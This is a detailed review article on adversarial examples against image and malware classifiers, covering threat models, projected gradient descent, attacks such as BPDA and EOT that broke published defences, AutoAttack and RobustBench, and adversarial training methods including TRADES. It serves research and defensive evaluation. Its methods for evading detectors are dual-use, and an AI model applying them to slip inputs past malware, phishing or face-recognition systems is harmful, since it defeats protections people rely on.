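# Defending machine-learning classifiers against adversarial inputs: training methods, certificates and how far they generalise

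## Adversarial inputs and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, though a person would still judge the input correctly. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the brightness of each pixel in a photograph by an amount too small to notice, and a network that had recognised the object now misclassifies it. Spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers have the same weakness. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right answer on such inputs. Most researchers in this field try either to make models more robust or to test whether existing defences work.

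In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the earliest known adversarial inputs to 1988, and the first against the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. The modern literature starts in 2013, when two groups independently used a model's own gradients to construct such inputs. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, got malicious PDF files past detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, fooled image classifiers and named the inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then offered an explanation for them and a way of making them that takes very little computation.

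### Why small changes can flip a classifier

A classifier turns a list of numbers into a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an image, the numbers are pixel values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it classifies most of a set of labelled examples correctly, but training does not directly control how the scores change near those examples. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to an image can change a deep network's prediction, contrary to what researchers had generally assumed.

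That can happen even in a very simple classifier, such as one with 1,000 inputs and two classes. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and for one picture of a cat the total is 0.2. The attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one. Each change reduces the total by only about 0.00031, but all 1,000 together reduce it by 0.31. The total falls to −0.11, so the classifier outputs "dog".

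Goodfellow and colleagues' general formula for the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change to any one input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With ε and m unchanged, the shift would be 0.03 for a model with 100 inputs and 3.1 for one with 10,000, although the attacker's change would look no bigger.

The attack works because the changes are coordinated. If the attacker instead moved each of the 1,000 inputs up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the total would typically move by about 0.01, a twentieth of what is needed. Experiments also show that coordinated changes do far more damage than random ones. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, with pixel values from 0 to 1. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits,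 yet the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Coordinated changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and coordinated changes of at most 0.25 per pixel raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People could still read the altered digits without trouble, because MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink.

It is less clear how far this arithmetic explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it carries over because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train, and their one-step attack did fool a deep network on 89.4% of MNIST digits. Their argument assumes that the network's output is close to linear near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this assumption with measurements showing that the path from an image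 to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The cat-and-dog model therefore proves that many small coordinated changes can be enough to fool a classifier, but not that they fully explain adversarial inputs in deep networks. Attackers need only the gradient, so they can succeed even if the explanation is incomplete.

### What the attacker may do

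A claim that a model is robust is meaningless unless it specifies what the model is robust against. An attacker allowed to make any change could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. A threat model defines what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible to falsify or trivial to falsify.

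An attacker may want the classifier to give any wrong answer or a specific one. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker, as when a malware writer wants a detector to classify a malicious file as harmless.

Capability covers what the attacker may change and by how much. For images, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, written ε, and measure the change in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The choice of norm and budget can determine whether a model is robust on a given picture. In the example above, the attacker's change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.99. If the threat model had instead allowed an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, an attacker could have lowered the total by at most 0.16, and the model would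 still have classified the picture as a cat.

Budgets are small because the method assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a large budget can break this assumption. One earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but anyone who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same flat grey, which makes the images impossible for any classifier to tell apart.

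Outside images, the natural limits on an attacker's changes are different. Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF detectors that counted keywords in a file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add, up to a limit on the total number of keywords added. Under this limit, the best attack on a linear detector concentrates its changes instead of spreading them thinly. It adds the keyword with the most useful weight until it reaches a cap, then moves to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection.

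Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs around the particular defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, though NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, creates adversarial inputs for it, and uses them against the original. An experiment by Mądry and colleagues illustrates how much knowledge of the model helps. They trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. A seven-step attack with full access to the network reduced accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack reduced it to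 64.2% when built on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when built on a copy with ordinary training.

A defence should not rely on secrecy. Biggio and colleagues found that attacks using a substitute detector built from only 100 sample files worked nearly as well as attacks with full knowledge of the real one. Security engineers assume that a defence's design will leak, and Carlini and colleagues want defences tested on that assumption. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) holds that any credible threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and query the model. It also rules out artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

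All of this concerns evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model. In poisoning, the attacker plants or alters training data so that training produces a faulty model. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, treats the two as separate problems, as does NIST. A backdoor attack needs access at both stages, because the attacker first trains the model to respond to a trigger pattern and later puts that pattern in an input. The robustness measurements described below test an already trained model for evasion.

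### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), whose two main steps are following a gradient and pulling the result back inside a distance limit. Biggio and colleagues combined these steps earlier, and Mądry and colleagues gave the attack the form that most of the field adopted.

The attacker begins with a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class: 0.1 when that probability is 90%, 2.3 when it is 10%. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. The attacker holds the weights still and raises the loss by changing the image. The same software computes the gradient in both cases, and here it gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. One step of the attack is then

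x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L) )

where x(t) is the image after t steps, ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to that image, α the step size and Π the projection.

Taking the sign of the gradient keeps only its directions, not its sizes, so every pixel moves up or down by the same α. This is the best use of a small step under an ℓ∞ budget, because every pixel has the same allowance. The projection keeps each pixel within that allowance. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so if a step moves it to 109, the projection sets it to 108. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole change to the permitted length. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats the process.

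On the cat-and-dog model, PGD with a step size of 2/255 lowers the total from 0.2 to 0.12, 0.04, −0.04 and then −0.11. The answer flips at the third step. The fourth reaches the 8/255 limit, and the projection cancels every step after that. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so a single step of 8/255, which is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, would give the same result. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and PGD finds adversarial examples that the single step misses.

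PGD may still get stuck, because the loss has many local peaks within the budget and a climb from one starting point reaches only one of them. The attacker therefore starts from a random point within the budget and can restart from others, and the attack succeeds if any run does. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images and found many separate peaks with very similar loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

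Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD as ordinarily run can be a much weaker attack than its reputation suggests. One fault is the fixed step size, which they replaced with a rule that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant causes this without changing any of its decisions. One published CIFAR-10 model looked more robust than it was because the gradient vanished for almost every pixel. Dividing its scores by a constant before running PGD gave a much more accurate measure of its robustness.

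### Upper and lower bounds

The ideal measure of robustness is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. There are too many possible changes to test them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8 allows up to 17 settings for each, so the number of permitted images has more than 3,700 digits. Random sampling does not help much either. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

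True robustness can be bounded from above and below. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under a stated attack, is an upper bound. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that can be inspected, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction on that image. When the proof method fails, the image may still be robust.

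The table shows invented results for one model on 100 images, tested twice at the same budget.

| | First attack and proof method | Stronger attack, tighter proof method |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 10 | 10 |
| Right, but the attack succeeds | 35 | 41 |
| Right; the attack fails and so does the proof | 15 | 5 |
| Right, with a certificate | 40 | 44 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy (upper bound) | 55% | 49% |
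| Certified accuracy (lower bound) | 40% | 44% |

The model is the same in both columns. The first test put its true robustness between 40% and 55%, and the second narrowed that range to between 44% and 49%. Measured robust accuracy fell from 55% to 49% because the first attack was too weak.

Robust accuracy falls as the attack used to measure it gets stronger, so a figure quoted without its attack is close to useless. At a budget of 8, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Their MNIST network fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when the attack went from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and twenty starts.

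### How use differs from the test

Every robustness figure comes from evaluating a model, usually in isolation, on a fixed set of digital images, using a specific attack or proof method and a perturbation budget in a specific norm. Each of these conditions can differ in deployment.

The attacker may use a better algorithm than the tester did. Croce and Hein combined their two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, one of which needs no gradients, and ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10%. Certificates don't have this problem, because the guarantee does not depend on how the attacker searches (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025, *Position*).

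A certificate gives no guarantee against changes of a different kind or a larger size than it covers. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture alters many pixels by large amounts, and Cullen and colleagues note that the usual norm budgets are unlikely to cover such changes. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 0.3, held up well to changes up to that size but lost accuracy sharply just beyond it. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test, arguing that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. They recommend also testing any proposed general defence for images with rotations, shifts, noise and common corruptions such as blur.

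The data will also be new, and a certificate applies to only one image. Carlini and colleagues stress that proofs for a test set prove nothing about any image outside it. If new images come from the same source as the test set, the test figure is a fair estimate of how often certificates will hold for them. It may not be under distribution shift, when the images differ in kind from those in training or testing. An operator can often compute a certificate for a new image, but without the true label they cannot tell whether the certified prediction is correct.

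A physical attacker cannot set pixel values. They can print a pattern and put it in front of a camera, but the pattern has to work despite variation in distance, angle, light and lens. NIST cites eyeglass frames that defeated face recognition, and the altered stop sign in DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is another example. In one respect the physical attacker has more freedom, because a sticker or a pair of glasses need not be invisible.

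Finally, the model is usually one part of a larger system of other models, rules and people, which can help either the attacker or the defender. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) sets a modest standard for researchers who claim a security purpose. They should identify at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would face the rules they study. A commercial phishing-page detector described by NIST shows why this standard is useful. The detector combines several models and sends the pages it is unsure of to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such pages. The people who made them had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than using anything like PGD.

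## Published defences that failed against attacks designed for them

Robust accuracy measures how often attacks fail, so a defence can raise it either by making the model harder to fool or by making it harder for the attack to find the inputs that still fool it. Many published defences only hindered the search. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle of more than a decade in which researchers propose defences and others break them with adaptive attacks. In an early example from 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they tested.

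### Nine defences from one conference

The best-known re-evaluation is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. The researchers broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partly, each within the threat model its designers had chosen.

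The two defences that held were adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, and a closely related method. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The related method kept 15% at half that budget, but its designers had tested it properly and claimed only 16%.

Gradients can become useless in three ways. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with jumps in it. If a filter rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels, a very small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the computed gradient is zero. Larger changes can still alter the rounded value and fool the model. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, also has jumps because it replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes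 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to zero by running the defence unchanged but computing the gradient as if the jumps were smooth slopes. They named this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. One of the seven defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random choice gets a direction that may be useless for the next. Attackers can instead average the gradient over many random choices, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The designers of the resizing defence had measured 32.8% accuracy and dismissed a broader attack of this kind as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced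 accuracy to 0.0%.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence processes the image through many rounds of computation, because the gradient through the whole chain is a product of one factor per round. Over 50 rounds, halving the gradient each time leaves about 10⁻¹⁵ of it, while multiplying it by 1.5 each time makes it more than 600 million times larger. PixelDefend had this problem because it used a generative model to rewrite each picture into a more typical one before classifying it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and thought an attack through the whole system impractical. BPDA avoided differentiating through the long chain and reduced accuracy to 9%.

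Athalye and colleagues had only partial success against Defense-GAN, a similar defence tested on MNIST, where their attack worked on 45% of images. They showed that adversarial examples exist even among the images that its generative model can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave those examples unchanged, but the real version was imperfect enough to disrupt them.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

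One explanation for these failures was that few designers had tried to break their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one. They contacted all the designers before publishing, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

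Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, not at random, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. But they fixed the list before they knew the outcomes, and they needed only existing techniques, which the original testers also had but used badly.

The first of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at any one point is almost no guide to the scores nearby. Combined with adversarial training, the defence reportedly reached 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of size 8/255. Its designers had tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, which they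 considered the strongest black-box test.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then estimated the average slope of the loss around each image from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies, which smoothed out the fluctuations, and used that slope to guide the attack. Accuracy dropped from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have left the model far more robust. With the defence in place, training used only attacks that the masking had severely weakened, so the model never learned to resist effective ones.

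The second example, ensemble diversity, has no such masking. It trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers and averages their outputs, in the hope that one change will not fool them all. The designers reported 48.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual budget. Their attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. An attack starting from the original image could therefore reach the limit at a given pixel only if all ten steps moved that pixel in the same direction.

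Tripling the attack's step size cut accuracy to 26%, a loss of nearly half the claimed accuracy. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the remaining images with a different method, which starts from a badly distorted, misclassified picture and moves back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it reduced accuracy to 0%.

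Mixup inference blends each input with other images before classifying it. The original paper reported about 57% accuracy against its own adaptive attack at a perturbation size of 8/255, but a later evaluation measured 43.9%. The underlying model, which was adversarially trained, scored 42.5% without blending, so blending added only 1.4 percentage points.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, proposed by Nie and colleagues in 2022, revived PixelDefend's idea with a much better generative model. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic pictures by removing noise in many small steps and needs no adversarial examples in training. The defender first adds random noise to the incoming image, enough to mask the attacker's small change but not the object. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Denoising can also support a certificate,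 but DiffPure's figures come from running attacks against it.

The approach is also very hard to test because it is random and puts a long chain of computation in front of the classifier, two of the conditions that had misled testers in 2018. DiffPure's designers knew this and built an adaptive attack that passed gradients back through the denoising process. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy under that attack was 70.64%, compared with about 65% for the best defences of other kinds on the same size of network. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports a stronger attack that reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%, about 18 points below those other defences.

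The choice of attack was part of the problem. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found plain PGD more effective against purification than AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks described below. *ADBM* (2024) argued that even the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure were insufficient. It instead used PGD with the full gradient through every denoising step, averaged over many random draws. Adding more draws or steps did not raise the success rate, which is good evidence that the attack had converged. The attack took so much computation that the researchers used only 512 test images, three times over.

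Some later variants steered the denoising with an extra guidance signal, but their designers did not consider that an attacker could target it. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) puts the resulting loss of robust accuracy at 22.78%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) still named randomness and the computation required for full gradients as the main obstacles to measuring how robust these defences are. Purification seems to offer some protection, since 46.88% is far above the robust accuracy of an undefended network, but like any accuracy measured under attack, that figure is only an upper bound on the true robustness.

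### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Comparing a hundred defences is impractical if a good test of each one takes weeks of expert work. Croce and Hein also observed that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines often produced poor evaluations, so they wanted a test that needs no tuning. Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images on which the earlier ones failed. They ran it on more than 50 published classifiers.

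The first two are their improved versions of PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a new loss called the difference of logits ratio. Logits are the raw class scores, and the ratio is

DLR = −(z_correct − z_rival) / (z_first − z_third)

where z_rival is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores overall. With scores of 9, 6 and 1 and the first class correct, DLR is −3/8. It turns positive once a wrong class takes the lead. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it unchanged, so a model cannot hide its gradient by inflating its scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients at all, so it can catch some of the defences that merely hide them.

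The new loss lowered robust accuracy more than the automatic step size did. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy. The automatic step size alone lowered this to 54.00%, the new loss alone to 50.47%, and the two together to 48.53%.

Tramèr and colleagues disagree with part of the premise. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen of their defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein themselves call AutoAttack a minimum test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, gets round the dispute by admitting only models on which automation is likely to work. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set three conditions:

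- The model's gradients with respect to its input must not be zero in general.
- The model must give the same output every time it sees the same input.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. They also exclude diffusion purification because it is random. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules bias the leaderboard, but they thought it worse to list defences whose robustness might be drastically overstated. They promise to relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear.

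The benchmark's organisers run AutoAttack themselves on admitted models, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest accuracy found. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool.

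### Limits of a fixed test

Because the four attacks are public, designers may tune their models to resist those four and little else. Croce and colleagues warned of this and invited outside attacks partly to counter it. There is little sign of such tuning so far among admitted models. Extra attacks lowered the top entry's score in an early version of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard only from 66.58% to 66.56%. Weakening the test also makes little difference. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the images, and its scores were only about 0.5% above the leaderboard's.

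A fixed budget is a different limitation, because a leaderboard at 8/255 doesn't show which model does better at 4/255 or 12/255. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, address this with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to each image that fools the model. One run therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget. For example, if the smallest changes for three images were 2/255, 6/255 and 12/255, robust accuracy would be two in three at a budget of 4/255 and one in three at 8/255. They chose the best mix of these attacks on 17 models and tested it on 13 others.

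At the usual budgets, the new mix and AutoAttack were almost equally strong under ℓ∞, with AutoAttack ahead by 0.2 points on average. This is further evidence against serious over-fitting, which a different set of attacks might have exposed, although the new mix includes a modified version of AutoAttack's PGD. Under ℓ2, the new mix was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. One ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%.

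Scionis and colleagues also found that rankings depend on the budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as the budget varied. Some movement is inevitable, because ranking models by robust accuracy at a very small budget is nearly the same as ranking them by clean accuracy. Under ℓ∞, they found only one pair of models whose order reversed beyond the standard budget. The case for replacing AutoAttack is therefore stronger for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞, the setting most researchers use. All the attacks in the new mix also need gradients, so, as its designers acknowledge, it cannot fairly test defences that obfuscate gradients.

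### Signs of a weak evaluation

Readers can often find signs of a faulty evaluation in the published numbers without running any code. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur when an attack is working, and the re-evaluations contain examples of these and some further signs.

- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack. The re-measured figure was 30%.
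- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps, which suggests that the longer attack got stuck.
- Random changes fool the model where gradient attacks fail.
- Accuracy stops falling as the budget grows.
- Accuracy stays well above guessing at an enormous budget. One ensemble based on error-correcting codes scored nearly 40% at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture flat grey. At 0.031, its accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5%.
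- An adaptive attack does hardly better than one that ignores the defence.
- The attacks took few steps or had only one start, and nobody checked whether more would help.
- The list of attacks is long but consists of close relatives. Ensemble diversity had survived three variants of PGD that tend to fail together.

Implementations of the same attack differ, so reporting that a defence withstood a respected attack is not enough to show that the defence is robust. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying on unvalidated off-the-shelf attack code, especially for safety or regulatory purposes.

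A paper can also show none of these signs because it reports too little. One of the thirteen defences tried to detect adversarial images by adding noise and watching how the scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear red flag in the results, which contained little beyond detection rates. They then built adversarial images whose scores resembled those of ordinary pictures, even under noise. The detector caught none of them, though it occasionally flagged unaltered images.

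## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Adversarial training remained effective when researchers broke most other defences, and the strongest models on the RobustBench leaderboard still rely on it. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images altered by their one-step attack, but the version that lasted uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack.

### The min-max objective

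Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change, S for the set of changes within the budget, L for the loss and E for the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the most damaging permitted change to each image. The trainer then chooses weights that keep the average loss low on the changed images, which is the outer minimization. If the loss at the true maximum were low enough, no permitted change could fool the network. PGD only approximates that maximum, so adversarial training does not produce a certificate.

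On CIFAR-10, the training loop of Mądry and colleagues works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of 2/255 on each image.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.
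5. Repeat with the next batch. When an image comes round again, attack it afresh from a new random point.

Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, even though different weights would have led to different attacks. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions when the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

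The attack greatly increases the computation needed for training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of computing a prediction. An ordinary training step takes about three: one for the prediction and two for the gradient with respect to the weights. Each PGD step adds about two more, one for the prediction and one for the gradient with respect to the image. By this count, a training step with seven PGD steps takes nearly six times as much computation as an ordinary one. The ten-step version that later researchers adopted takes 27 forward passes, nine times the ordinary amount.

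Training with a one-step attack would take much less compute, but Mądry and colleagues found that it gave no protection against PGD at large perturbation budgets. A one-step attack produces such a narrow range of adversarial examples that the network can learn to handle only those.

Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need to be larger. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but the boundary often has to bend to avoid a small square around every point as well. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, even though the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, they therefore made the layers of their network ten times wider.

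### TRADES

The min-max objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up in return for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split a model's errors under attack into two groups: images that it misclassifies before any change, and images that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

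L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the set of class probabilities that the network gives the unaltered image and f(x′) the set that it gives an attacked version. The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss, which keeps clean accuracy high. The right-hand term measures how far an attack can shift the network's probabilities, whatever the correct label is. Lowering it pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The number β sets the balance between the two.

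For example, suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 62% to 60% on one image and from 95% to 60% on another. The loss of Mądry and colleagues is the same for both images. If TRADES uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, its right-hand term is close to zero for the first image and much larger for the second.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β. At β = 0.1, its clean accuracy was 91.3% and its robust accuracy 26.5%. At β = 1 the figures were 87.0% and 44.7%, and at β = 5 they were 81.7% and 50.6%. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack.

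The right-hand term needs no label, so it can also use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which a conventionally trained model labels the extra images, so both terms can use them.

### Robust over-fitting

The lead of TRADES over the older method turned out to depend largely on when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks can get worse on test images as training continues, which seldom happens to networks trained on ordinary images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, reducing the size of the weight adjustments after 100 and 150 passes through the training set. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% just after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of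 training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The network was learning details of the training images that did not carry over to new ones, a problem Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting.

TRADES over-fits as well. When Rice and colleagues reproduced it, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its peak to 49.4% by the end of training. The published TRADES figure came from a network saved near the peak, and plain adversarial training did just as well when stopped at its own peak. Both peak figures are slightly too high because the networks were chosen for their scores on the test images. A fairer procedure would use a separate set of images to decide when to stop.

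The drop was larger on ImageNet, where robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 fell from 37.3% at its best to about 14.5% at the end of training.

Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalising large weights, hiding parts of each training image and blending images together. None did better than stopping training early, and changing the size of the network did not prevent overfitting. Only adding unlabelled images improved on early stopping. With them, results fluctuated from one pass through the training data to the next, but the best networks were more robust than those obtained by early stopping alone.

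### Rising scores on CIFAR-10

Later progress on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on extra training images. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, but a generative model can produce millions of similar ones. Gowal and colleagues added generated images to adversarial training in 2021, and Wang and colleagues used a better generator to reach 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 73.71%.

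At least two models have since passed that figure. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Earlier record-holders had used convolutional networks called WideResNets. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a RobustBench result of 75.28% for MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The newest model on the leaderboard in Bunzel's survey also dates from 2024, so more recent models may have scored higher.

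| CIFAR-10 model, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20-step PGD |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 20-step PGD |
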